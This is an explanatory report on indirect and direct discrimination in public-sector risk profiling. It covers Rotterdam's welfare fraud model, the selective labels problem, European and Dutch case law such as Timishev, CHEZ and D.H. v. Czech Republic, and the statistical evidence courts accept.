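# Indirect discrimination in risk profiling: what audits of public-sector selection algorithms must show

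## How risk profiling selects people for investigation, and which laws apply

Risk profiling is a way for an authority to decide whom to check. A tax office, welfare department or border force that cannot examine everyone may choose people at random, or it may concentrate on those who share features that it associates with fraud or error. If those features are more common in one ethnic group, in one sex or among disabled people, members of that group face more investigations than others, even though the profile does not include ethnicity, sex or disability. European law treats this as indirect discrimination unless the authority can justify it, and United States law has a similar doctrine called disparate impact. Much of the argument in audits and court cases is about how large the difference has to be and who has to prove it.

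### From population to sanction

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a statistical model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, one recipient, Imane, was placed in the high-risk group because of her background and personal history.

The process starts from everyone the authority could have selected for the check, which auditors call the reference population. This group can be narrower than the national population. The *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), an assessment framework by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) for authorities that use risk profiles, gives the example of inspectors looking for fraud in one branch of small business. The right comparison is with the firms in that branch, whose owners may have a different ethnic make-up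 from the country as a whole.

In the next stage, the preselection, the authority applies a criterion, profile or score to this population to determine who goes forward. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained Rotterdam's model, source code and training data, found that the model took 315 inputs about each person and returned a number between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, command of Dutch, neighbourhood and caseworkers' impressions. A second excerpt on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site describes one such impression, a note in a recipient's file that her clothing, make-up or hairstyle did not suit a job application. Officials ranked all recipients by score and referred people in the top 10 per cent. In an average year about 1,000 of them came under investigation.

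Human triage may follow, in which an employee reads the flagged files and drops those with an innocent explanation. It is unclear how much of this happened in Rotterdam. According to the article about Imane, officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate, but Lighthouse Reports wrote in *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* that the city automatically put people with high scores under investigation. The difference matters legally because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Institute regards wholly automated risk profiling as unlawful. Triage is also a limited safeguard against unequal selection, because an employee who sees only flagged files can remove people from the list but cannot add people who were not flagged.

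Investigations in Rotterdam ranged from checks of bank statements and proof of address to home visits in which, by some accounts, officers went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors then led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the end of the benefit, and Lighthouse Reports counted hundreds of terminations since 2018. The city said its aim was to find changes in people's circumstances early, so that nobody receives too much or too little for long. It stopped using the model in 2021, after external auditors found that recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

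Each step can change the make-up of the remaining group, so the Institute asks authorities to identify and test each selection moment. It also counts broader choices as risk profiling, such as a decision to send more inspectors to a particular neighbourhood. Officers go through the same steps much faster in face-to-face checks. The Institute's press release *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025, English version) contrasts selection from files, as at a tax office, with live checks by police or border officers, who often choose people based on what they see in the moment. A roadside officer makes the whole preselection alone and may not record the reason.

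### Rules written by staff and models trained on past cases

Some criteria in a risk profile come from statistics. The Dutch tax administration, for example, checks deductions for an owner-occupied home more often in the year of purchase, because its analysis found that first claims contain errors far more often than average. Other criteria come from reasoning without data. An inspectorate may look harder at the books of firms that handle a lot of cash, and one municipal welfare office argued that recipients over 55 were more likely than younger ones to own (inherited) assets. The rest come from professional experience or intuition, as when an agency trains its officers to recognise suspicious behaviour.

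A risk profile can be very simple. To find students who wrongly received a grant, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education used a profile with three criteria: type of education, age and distance from the parental address (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*). Students in vocational education, younger students and students who lived near their parents received higher risk scores. The agency scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. The criteria appear neutral, but they led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for over ten years.

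Rotterdam instead used software to derive the pattern from earlier cases. Its data scientists assembled 12,707 past investigations, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", with unintentional breaches counted as fraud. They then trained a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's record, such as whether the person is a woman, and outputs a number. The city's model had 500 trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Age had almost three times the influence of the next most important input. The model gave young people higher scores, although nobody in the city had written a rule that they should face more checks. By Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection.

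### How past checks distort the data

A model trained on past cases reflects the choices made in selecting those cases. In Rotterdam's training data, about half of the people carried the fraud label, but when the city checked randomly chosen recipients, it found some breach in only about 21 per cent. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of recipients, so a representative file would have held about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's held only 52. The model thus gave age the most weight with almost no evidence about young people.

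Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is known only for people whom somebody decided to check. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists policing and financial auditing among the many fields where researchers have encountered it. Let *Y* = 1 mean that a person broke the rule, *D* = 1 that the authority checked that person, and *X* the person's recorded features. The authority wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but from its files it can estimate only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). The two are equal only if, among people with the same features, the choice of whom to check was unrelated to who had broken the rule. A random draw meets that condition, but selection based on a good anonymous tip does not, because a good tip points to someone who broke the rule.

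Lighthouse Reports used tips to explain the danger of training a model on unrepresentative cases. Suppose that 20 per cent of both men and women on benefits break a rule. The authority checks 100 women after tips and finds 50 breaches, then checks 100 men drawn by lot and finds 20. A model trained on these 200 files will associate being a woman with rule-breaking and rank women higher. The next round of checks then falls mostly on women, so the new files contain few men whose data could correct the association. Rotterdam trained its model on a mix of random samples, cases the model itself had selected and themed investigations, which could target, for instance, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Which groups this mix caused the model to rank higher or lower remains unknown, because the city did not release the labels.

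Counting detected cases per group produces a different error. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 recipients and the same 20 per cent rate of rule-breaking. If inspectors check 200 people in one and 50 in the other, they will find about 40 cases and about 10, and the first neighbourhood will look four times as fraudulent. The Institute warns that selective checks skew statistics in this way, and that the statistics then seem to confirm the profile. Rotterdam was less exposed to this error because it trained its algorithm only on people it had investigated.

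The missing outcomes matter less for some audit questions than for others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what an auditor can infer about accuracy and fairness when outcomes are only partly visible. Statistical parity, one of its example fairness measures, compares how often each group receives a decision, so it needs no outcomes. Classification error, its example of an accuracy measure, does need them. An auditor can therefore establish that a profile selects one group more often without knowing who broke the rules, but cannot establish from the same records that this group broke them more often.

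Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further, arguing that authorities train models on administrative records collected for other purposes, and that more data or better technique can never fully remove the resulting bias because its causes lie in society. This claim is too strong for bias caused by selection, since random checks do remove the distortion that selective checking introduces. Random checks do not, however, remove any error or prejudice in how investigators decide what counts as a breach.

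### What counts as risk profiling

The Institute defines risk profiling as selecting or categorising people for checks by general criteria that the authority presumes to be predictive, when it has no concrete information about an actual breach or offender. The word "risk" can mislead, because the profile usually serves to uncover a breach that has already happened. Criteria may concern a person, a file, a situation or observed behaviour. A single criterion given as an oral instruction is enough, without a database.

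Police pursuing a suspect use concrete information. A witness's description of a robber, for example, comes from a particular crime and is no longer useful once police have caught him. A risk profile describes a type of person and stays in force indefinitely. Some cases fall in between, as when a mayor and police chief receive intelligence, without names, that rival groups of football hooligans plan to fight. The Institute leaves such cases outside its framework because the information is specific and the measure temporary, but the ban on discrimination still applies.

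Under this definition, a person who matches a profile is legally no more a suspect than a person drawn by lot, which officials can easily forget. Amnesty International similarly defines risk profiling as targeting people based on group probabilities instead of their own conduct, and wants states to prohibit it in law enforcement, migration and social security. The Institute finds no such general prohibition in current law. Dutch courts have repeatedly accepted risk profiling in principle, provided it does not discriminate or breach other rights.

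### Why selection itself is a disadvantage

Selection can disadvantage people even if a check harms only those who broke a rule. The Institute reasons that nobody in the reference population is under suspicion, so the people selected and those not selected are in the same position, and only the profile separates them. A person who is selected is more likely to be sanctioned than someone who committed the same breach and was not selected. In Rotterdam, where "fraud" included honest mistakes, two recipients with the same error on a form could therefore face very different odds of a repayment demand.

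If people's chance of being checked differs by a characteristic such as ethnic origin, the Institute treats the higher chance as a disadvantage, even if the check goes unnoticed and finds nothing. It also identifies a harm to the group, because more checks detect more breaches among its members, and the resulting figures damage the whole group's reputation. The intrusiveness of the check matters later, when a court or auditor asks whether the selection was proportionate. A silent search of the population register then weighs less than a home visit, but both count as unequal treatment.

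### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnic origin, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The lists differ between legal instruments. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists sex, race, colour, language, religion and several more, and ends with "other status", which the European Court of Human Rights has used to add age and disability.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a trait. A border officer who picks out travellers by skin colour does this.

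Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Selection by postcode is the standard example in risk profiling. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain Dutch neighbourhoods, so a profile that targets those postcodes will select them more often. Intent is not required, according to the European Court of Human Rights registry's *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025).

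A proxy is a criterion that produces the unequal effect because it correlates with the protected trait. One Dutch example is a recently issued citizen service number, because an adult who has one has probably just immigrated. Rotterdam left race, ethnicity and place of birth out of its model, but about 20 of the 315 inputs measured language. Lighthouse Reports ran the model on two copies of the training data, one in which everybody spoke poor Dutch and one in which everybody spoke it well. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when they spoke poor Dutch. The journalists noted that language is an imperfect proxy for origin, since many immigrants from countries such as the United States do not speak Dutch either. Rotterdam pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read poorly, but it concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.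 A claimant could also rely on language directly under Article 14, because the article names it.

Objective justification is the defence that unequal treatment serves a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a ban on covering the face in public affected Muslim women who wore the full veil more than others, but found the ban justified.

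### Which law covers which check

The Convention applies to every public authority in the states of the Council of Europe, but Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. The facts must fall within the wider ambit of one of those rights, though they need not breach it. The Court has applied Article 14 to welfare benefits through the right to property, and to eligibility for tax relief. But an identity check comes under the right to private life only if the person has an arguable claim that officers acted on physical or ethnic grounds, for instance because they stopped only people of one appearance and had no other apparent reason.

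Protocol No. 12 to the Convention removes the need for this link. It forbids discrimination by any public authority, and its explanatory report extends this to discretionary decisions and to "any other act or omission". Twenty states have ratified it. According to the list in *Protocol No. 12 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, on the Dutch government's treaty database (the Verdragenbank), it has bound the Netherlands since April 2005. Germany has signed without ratifying, and France, Sweden and Britain are not on the list.

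European Union law is stronger but applies more narrowly. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a long, open list of grounds, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the race equality directive, covers public bodies in listed fields, including employment, education, social protection and social advantages, but it prohibits discrimination only on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. According to a summary of a report on the directive on Parltrack, a site that follows the European Parliament's work, the directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality and does not affect rules on entry and residence.

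The UN's International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination applies to all public authorities and obliges states to repeal rules that lead to racial discrimination. It does not forbid states from giving citizens and non-citizens different rights. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act (*Algemene wet gelijke behandeling*) implements the race directive and applies to risk profiling in private dealings and social protection. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers the exercise of public functions generally and defines race to include nationality.

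| Instrument | Benefits check | Income-tax check | Border or identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the Convention | Yes, through the right to property | Yes, through the right to property | Only if the check affects private life |
| Protocol No. 12 (Netherlands; not France, Sweden, Britain or Germany) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 21 of the EU Charter | Where EU law governs the case, as with ethnic origin | Rarely; VAT checks are different | Where officers apply EU border rules |
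| Directive 2000/43 | Yes, for ethnic origin | Not among its listed fields | Not among its listed fields |
| UN race convention | Yes | Yes | Yes, except distinctions between citizens and non-citizens |
| Dutch Equal Treatment Act | Yes, for race | No | No |
| Equality Act 2010 (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exemptions for some immigration decisions |

Someone who alleges ethnic discrimination in a Dutch benefits case can thus invoke almost every relevant law. The specific statutes do not cover income tax, so different laws can apply within a single organisation. The Dutch tax administration, which has also paid out childcare allowances, is bound by the Equal Treatment Act when it checks allowances, but only by the Constitution and the general treaties when it checks income-tax returns. The applicable law also depends on the type of tax. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), a Swedish case, the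 EU's Court of Justice held that penalties for false VAT declarations implement EU law, so the Charter applies to them.

Legal protection is weakest for border and street checks. A traveller in the Netherlands can invoke Protocol No. 12 against any selection by the border police, but a traveller in France or Sweden must first show that the check affected their private life. Britain's statute covers more in this area than the EU directive, but it allows ministers to authorise some distinctions by nationality or ethnic origin in immigration matters.

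The lists of protected characteristics leave two further gaps. Directive 2000/78, the EU's directive on age and disability, concerns employment, so a welfare recipient whom a model selects for being young must rely on the Convention or national law. Neither the race directive nor the part of the Dutch Act on social protection covers nationality. But people of one nationality often share an ethnic origin, so a profile that selects by nationality can still amount to indirect discrimination on the ground of race.

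## When a selection criterion is direct discrimination

Whether a criterion discriminates directly or indirectly determines which defences an authority can use. Under the EU's race equality directive, an authority can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it is objectively justified. It can defend a direct distinction by ethnic origin only under the few exceptions the directive lists, such as a genuine requirement of a job. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act also allows only listed exceptions, and according to the Institute none of them covers risk profiling. A welfare office that scores people by ethnic origin therefore loses in court, however well the criterion predicts fraud. The law is less strict about some other traits. For example, the directive on age and disability lets states justify certain direct distinctions by age in employment.

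Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no closed list of exceptions, so formally the same test applies to direct and indirect discrimination. In practice, the European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons for any distinction by race, and in some cases it accepts no justification.

### The rule in Timishev

In 1999 Ilyas Timishev, a Chechen lawyer, tried to drive from one Russian republic in the Caucasus to another. Officers at a checkpoint turned him back because a superior had told them not to admit Chechens. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the Court found a breach of Article 14 taken together with the right to freedom of movement. It held that a difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnic origin can have no objective justification in a modern democratic society.

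The checkpoint order relied on ethnicity alone. Most profiles combine several indicators, so an authority can argue that ethnicity was only one factor among ten and did not determine who was selected. Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions on that argument.

### Ethnicity as one factor among several

The Dutch border police, the Royal Marechaussee, may stop people who have just arrived from another Schengen country to check their identity, nationality and right of residence, even without suspicion. On trains and buses they check everyone in the chosen carriages or vehicle, but on flights they select individual passengers. Intelligence staff draw up profiles of current migration patterns, with indicators such as route and travelling party, and officers select passengers who match several indicators. Policy allowed ethnic features as an indicator if they were based on objective information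 about a migration pattern and were never the only indicator.

Two travellers sued, together with Amnesty International and two other organisations. One traveller, a pilot who lived abroad and worked in the Netherlands, had flown through Rotterdam The Hague Airport four or five times between March and June 2015, and officers had checked him three times. The district court dismissed the case in 2021. It accepted that ethnicity might tip the balance in a particular selection, but considered it one of several indicators and not the most important.

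The Hague Court of Appeal reversed this ruling (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2023). The judges asked whether officers would have selected the same person if the ethnic feature had been absent and everything else had been the same. Several factors can each be decisive in this sense, just as an accident can have several causes, each of them necessary. The State had stressed that officers used ethnicity only where necessary, but the judges replied that a feature necessary to a selection must make a difference to it.

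As one example, the State described Vietnamese migrants who climbed into lorries at motorway rest areas by night to reach Britain. It argued that if officers saw two people of Asian appearance walking between the parked lorries at three in the morning, their appearance could be part of the reason for a check. The judges inferred that the officers would not have selected them without that appearance. Ethnicity was therefore decisive, so under *Timishev* the selection could not be justified. The court prohibited the border police from basing selections for these checks wholly or partly on race. The State did not appeal to the Supreme Court, so the ban is final, according to *Royal Netherlands Military Constabulary finally banned from profiling based on ethnicity* (2023), by the claimants' lawyers, Houthoff.

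The same test applies to a scoring model. Suppose a model refers everyone with 70 points or more and adds 5 points for foreign origin. It refers a person with 67 points from other factors only because of origin, but it would have referred a person with 80 anyway. The second person might lose an individual claim, but the policy would still be unlawful, because the appeal court required only a real threat that ethnicity would decide future selections. Amnesty International's *Discriminerende risicoprofielen* (2022), an explainer for Dutch authorities, treats the indicator as decisive in every case, since two people who differ only on that indicator always get different scores.

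The appeal court's reading of "decisive" is open to criticism. The court described a middle category, in which ethnicity makes a difference without being decisive and the state may still offer very weighty reasons. It then treated every factor that makes a difference as decisive, which leaves the middle category almost empty. This did not affect the outcome, because the court also tested the policy by the milder standard and it failed. The State had not shown that appearance is any evidence of nationality, which is a legal status, and had given no figures on how often the inference was right. It relied on a pilot in which checks made without intelligence information had found almost nothing, but it did not file the results, and the pilot did not isolate the effect of dropping the ethnic indicator alone.

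### Why crime statistics do not help

The State submitted no crime statistics, so the appeal court did not rule on them. Under the court's main reasoning, such statistics would have made no difference, because no evidence can justify a decisive ethnic criterion.

The Institute makes two empirical objections to the statistical argument: selective checks distort the figures, and differences between ethnic groups in crime figures often largely disappear after correction for income and other social factors. An authority with random checks and good income data might be able to answer both. The Institute also considers it unjust to hold the misconduct of some people against everyone who shares their ethnic background, an objection that does not depend on data. The ban on an accurate ethnic criterion rests on this principle, which people who judge a profile by its hit rate alone will not accept.

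Officers can still use ethnicity in a description of a particular suspect, subject to the strictest test. The judges in The Hague also left open whether officers could consider ethnicity when trying to help likely trafficking victims.

### Criteria that point to a group without naming it

*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six to seven metres up on pylons in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, to prevent tampering. In other districts, meters hung at about 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the race directive, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours.

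The Court also held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most inhabitants. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed several indications. The company had said in other cases that mainly Roma made the illegal connections. It offered no proof of the tampering, calling it common knowledge, and it had put all meters out of reach, including those of customers who had never touched theirs. Math (2026) explains in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, training slides for the Academy of European Law, that to rebut the presumption of discrimination the company had to show that its reasons were exclusively objective and unrelated to ethnic origin.

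*Jyske Finans* (2017) limited this reasoning. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his partner for a car loan. The lender asked him, but not his Danish-born partner, for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court of Justice found no direct discrimination. It reasoned, in a passage Rosenberg Khwaja quotes in another set of course slides, that ethnic origin depends on a range of factors, so country of birth alone cannot place someone in an ethnic group.

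The Court found no indirect discrimination either. It read "particular disadvantage" in the directive as a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin, but the lender's rule affected everyone born outside the two blocs. On this reading, a rule becomes harder to challenge the more widely it affects migrants. A Dutch profile that disadvantaged people with roots in Turkey, Ghana and Vietnam alike might not count as indirect discrimination, because it did not disadvantage one ethnic group in particular.

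The Institute follows *Jyske Finans* on direct discrimination but not on indirect discrimination. It agrees that using one ethnic factor alone, such as birthplace or language, usually does not amount to direct discrimination, unless the authority deliberately uses it as a marker of race. For indirect discrimination, it does not require a claimant to show that a particular group is affected, which it describes as a higher level of protection in the Netherlands. EU law permits this because the directive sets only minimum standards.

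The Court of Justice has since moved closer to the Institute's position. A Danish housing law requires municipalities to reduce public family housing in deprived areas where more than half the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" for five years. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the resulting terminations of their leases. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, considered the law direct discrimination, but the Grand Chamber did not go that far, as EU Law Analysis (2026) reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), a press release, sets out the points it decided:

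- Nationality or country of birth alone still does not establish ethnic origin.
- A criterion that covers several ethnic origins can nevertheless be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin, and the preparatory documents of a law can help to prove this.
- Indirect discrimination need not disadvantage only one ethnic group.

FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025) reproduces the operative part of the judgment, which leaves the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminates directly. It does if it is based on the ethnic origin of most inhabitants and treats everyone in areas above the 50 per cent threshold worse than people in comparable areas below it. The Court counted a greater risk of losing one's home as worse treatment, even before any eviction. By analogy, a greater chance of being investigated could count too, although a check is a much lighter burden than losing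 a home.

### Nationality in the childcare-benefit model

The European Court of Human Rights regards nationality as a suspect ground, but less so than race, because states created the status to distinguish citizens from others. An authority can nevertheless use it as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, the tax administration demanded large repayments from parents whom it wrongly treated as fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration's risk model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. Amnesty International's anonymised example, based on that finding, shows how the model combined this indicator with others into a score that could lead to an extra check. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud report about 100 to 150 people of one nationality, they began investigating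 all 6,047 applicants who held it. A later statistical analysis confirmed that people with a migration background were over-represented among those affected.

The Institute accepts nationality as a profiling criterion only if citizenship itself is relevant to the breach. Its examples are international sanctions against certain countries and tax offences that only or mainly people with several passports can commit. Even then, the profile must pass the ordinary justification test. Figures showing that nationality makes checks more effective are not enough, because a correlation does not establish that citizenship is connected to the rule.

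The childcare-benefit model fails this test. Citizenship or residence status may matter when an official decides whether someone is entitled to an allowance, but it does not explain why a parent without a Dutch passport would be more likely to misstate childcare hours. Amnesty International would allow no exception when authorities look for rule-breakers, and wants that work kept strictly separate from the award of benefits. The Institute's position is more workable for sanctions that apply by nationality, since a bank cannot enforce them without knowing its customers' nationality. Amnesty and the Institute would disagree about few other profiles.

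### Can an algorithm discriminate directly through a proxy?

Legal writers have mostly treated algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) expects that authorities and companies can easily avoid direct discrimination by barring their algorithms from using protected characteristics. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) dispute this in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*. They argue that some systems discriminate directly even without a protected characteristic among their inputs, and that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination lets the users of such systems offer justifications that the law should not allow.

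British case law recognises two routes to direct discrimination. A decision-maker discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, even unconsciously. A criterion can also be inherently discriminatory, whatever the decision-maker's motives. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. Although the council had meant only to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because pension age itself depended on sex.

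A criterion can discriminate directly even if it does not affect every member of the protected group, as long as everyone it affects belongs to that group. The Court of Justice treats a refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination because only women can be pregnant, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. The same reasoning would apply to a recruitment model that marks down graduates of women's colleges.

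Postcode does not fit the second route, because even in a strongly segregated district some residents belong to other groups, and many members of the disadvantaged group live elsewhere. It can fit the first, as *CHEZ* shows, if officials choose a district because of its residents' origin. Amnesty International gives the example of police who add postcodes to a profile to check people of one origin more intensively, and calls this direct discrimination by a detour. The position is less clear when a model has learned to use postcode from old files. If inspectors once targeted the district because of its residents' origin, their reasons shaped the data, but a claimant would have to prove that this happened.

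Language alone is an even weaker basis for a claim of direct discrimination, because under *Jyske Finans* a single factor cannot establish ethnic origin. But that judgment may help claimants when a model has many inputs. If ethnic origin is a combination of language, religion, background and similar factors, a model that combines several of them could come close to reconstructing it. The Institute accepts that a combination of such criteria can amount to direct discrimination. That argument could have been made about Rotterdam's welfare model, which used language and neighbourhood as inputs, although nobody has shown that it combined them in this way.

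Near-perfect proxies are the hardest to classify. On some lists at the Dutch tax administration, investigators found a criterion that combined high healthcare costs with surnames ending in "IC", which is common among people with roots in south-eastern Europe. Suppose that such a rule selects 1,000 people and 980 of them have that background. Because the other 20 do not, the second route fails if courts require an exact match. The first route is much stronger, because it is hard to think of a reason for choosing those two letters that is unrelated to origin. The Institute draws a fine line between a "non-Western-sounding name", which it lists as an example of direct discrimination, and particular letters or letter combinations in a name, which it lists among the proxies that usually lead to indirect discrimination.

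One reply to Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth is that a model has no reasons, so the first route cannot apply to a correlation that software found by itself. This reply works against the first route but not the second, because *James* did not depend on a motive. Von Ungern-Sternberg also notes that discrimination law does not require a human actor, although she expects indirect discrimination to dominate.

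Nearly every input to a welfare model correlates somewhat with origin, including income and family size. If a strong correlation were enough for direct discrimination, courts would have to choose a cut-off, and an authority just above it could not justify its criterion even if it had a good reason for using it. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem, but it lets a designer escape the stricter rule by choosing a proxy that is only 98 per cent accurate. *CHEZ* partly solves this, because under it courts consider why the authority introduced or kept the criterion and so can catch a deliberate choice of that kind. This helps less when nobody intended the correlation. A claimant challenging inputs such as postcode and language will then usually have to argue indirect discrimination and show with figures that the profile affects one group more than others.

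## What statistical evidence courts and human-rights bodies accept

To decide whether a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, courts look at who is compared with whom, how large the difference is, and whether chance could explain it. The leading European cases concern dismissal rules, pensions, school placements and promotion tests, so auditors have to work out how the reasoning applies to risk profiles.

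Older legislation was more explicit about numbers, as the UK Supreme Court showed in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). Under Britain's Sex Discrimination Act 1975, the proportion of women who could comply with a rule had to be "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. A 1997 EU directive on sex discrimination referred to a "substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The race equality directive of 2000 and later directives require only a "particular disadvantage", and the EU's Court of Justice held in *CHEZ* that this need not be serious. When parties bring statistics, however, judges still tend to apply the older test.

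### How large the gap must be

In 1985 the British government raised the time employees had to work before they could claim unfair dismissal from one year to two. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about 15 months. They argued that the two-year rule discriminated against women, because fewer women than men stayed with one employer for two years.

The European Court of Justice, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), told the British courts to check whether a "considerably smaller percentage of women than men" could meet the requirement. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Unfair dismissal*, this means working out, separately for men and women in the workforce, what share could and could not meet it. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met it. The Court thought that these figures did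 not, on their face, show a considerably smaller percentage. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period.

British judges disagreed about what the figures showed. The High Court found the effect on women too small, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. When the case returned to the House of Lords, three judges found a considerable difference and two did not, according to *Seymour Smith result* (Barnett, 2000). Lord Slynn, in the minority, placed the figures in "borderline country". The women still lost because the majority accepted the government's justification. The gap later narrowed. Thompsons Solicitors' *R v Secretary of State for Employment ex parte Seymour-Smith and Perez* reports that by 1998 there were 19 qualifying women for every 20 qualifying men. The firm advised that claims based on the later figures would probably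 fail.

The same figures show that the rule excluded 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men, so women were about 1.4 times as likely to lose protection. Whether one counts the people affected or those unaffected matters much more for risk profiles, which select few people. Suppose that a profile selects 5 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another. Members of the first group are five times as likely to be checked, but a comparison of the shares not selected, 95 and 99 per cent, would show a gap of only four percentage points, less than half the gap in *Seymour-Smith*.

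A later Spanish case suggests that courts will count the people who are worse off. Spain excluded domestic workers from unemployment benefits by putting them in a special social security scheme. According to an article on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the special scheme covered 366,991 women and 17,171 men, while the general scheme covered 7,770,798 women and 8,101,899 men. The special scheme therefore covered 4.5 per cent of the women and 0.2 per cent of the men. The Court of Justice strongly suggested that this was enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, although the exclusion left more than 95 per cent of women unaffected.

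Courts also accept statistics on who makes up the disadvantaged group. Isabel Elbal Moreno had worked four hours a week for 18 years, which the Spanish pension rules converted into less than three years of contributions. In *Isabel Elbal Moreno v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social (INSS)* (2012), the Court of Justice found that the rules disadvantaged far more women than men, because at least 80 per cent of part-time workers in Spain were women, according to Agence Europe's *Discriminatory Spanish pensions legislation*.

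A figure of this kind means little without the make-up of the whole population for comparison. The 80 per cent figure in *Elbal Moreno* showed a disparity because women made up well under 80 per cent of the Spanish workforce. But if 80 per cent of the people a welfare office investigates have a migration background, and so do 80 per cent of all recipients, the figure is not evidence of a disparity. *Elbal Moreno* also did not make every rule on part-time work indirectly discriminatory. Violeta Villar Láiz later challenged another part of the Spanish pension calculation, arguing that most part-time workers were women. *The Spanish legislation on the calculation of retirement pensions for part-time workers* (2019), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the rule would breach EU law if it proved particularly disadvantageous to women.

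### Imperfect data on a very large gap

Between 1996 and 1999, authorities in the Czech city of Ostrava placed eighteen Roma children in special schools, which the law reserved for children with "mental deficiencies". Head teachers based their decisions on psychological tests and needed the parents' consent. The rules did not mention ethnic origin, and all children took the same tests.

In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the applicants relied on questionnaires sent in 1999 to the heads of Ostrava's 8 special schools and 69 primary schools. The European Court of Human Rights reported the totals and percentages, from which the remaining numbers can be calculated.

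| Pupils in Ostrava, 1999 | In special schools | In primary schools | Share in special schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 762 | about 754 | 50.3% |
| Not Roma | 598 | about 32,618 | 1.8% |

According to the judgment, a Roma child was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to be in a special school (the unrounded figure is closer to 28). A chamber of seven judges had nevertheless rejected the claim in 2006 by six votes to one, but the Grand Chamber reversed that decision by thirteen votes to four.

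According to the full judgment, published on the legal database BAILII, the Czech government objected that the figures reflected only head teachers' opinions, since nobody kept official records of pupils' ethnic origin. It also argued that they had no value without an assessment of Roma families' circumstances and attitude to education. The Grand Chamber conceded that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but accepted them because the government had neither disputed them nor offered alternatives, and because other sources supported them. The Czech authorities had themselves reported that Roma made up 80 to 90 per cent of pupils in some special schools. A Council of Europe committee cited unofficial estimates of up to 70 per cent, and the EU's racism monitoring centre reported that more than half of all Roma children attended such schools. The judges did not need the exact percentage,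 because every source showed that the number of Roma pupils in special schools was disproportionately high.

This case established the general rule that statistics are sufficient initial evidence if, on critical examination, they appear "reliable and significant". The government then has to explain the disparity. The Court did not examine what had happened to each child, because it held that the applicants, as members of the Roma community, had necessarily suffered the same discriminatory treatment.

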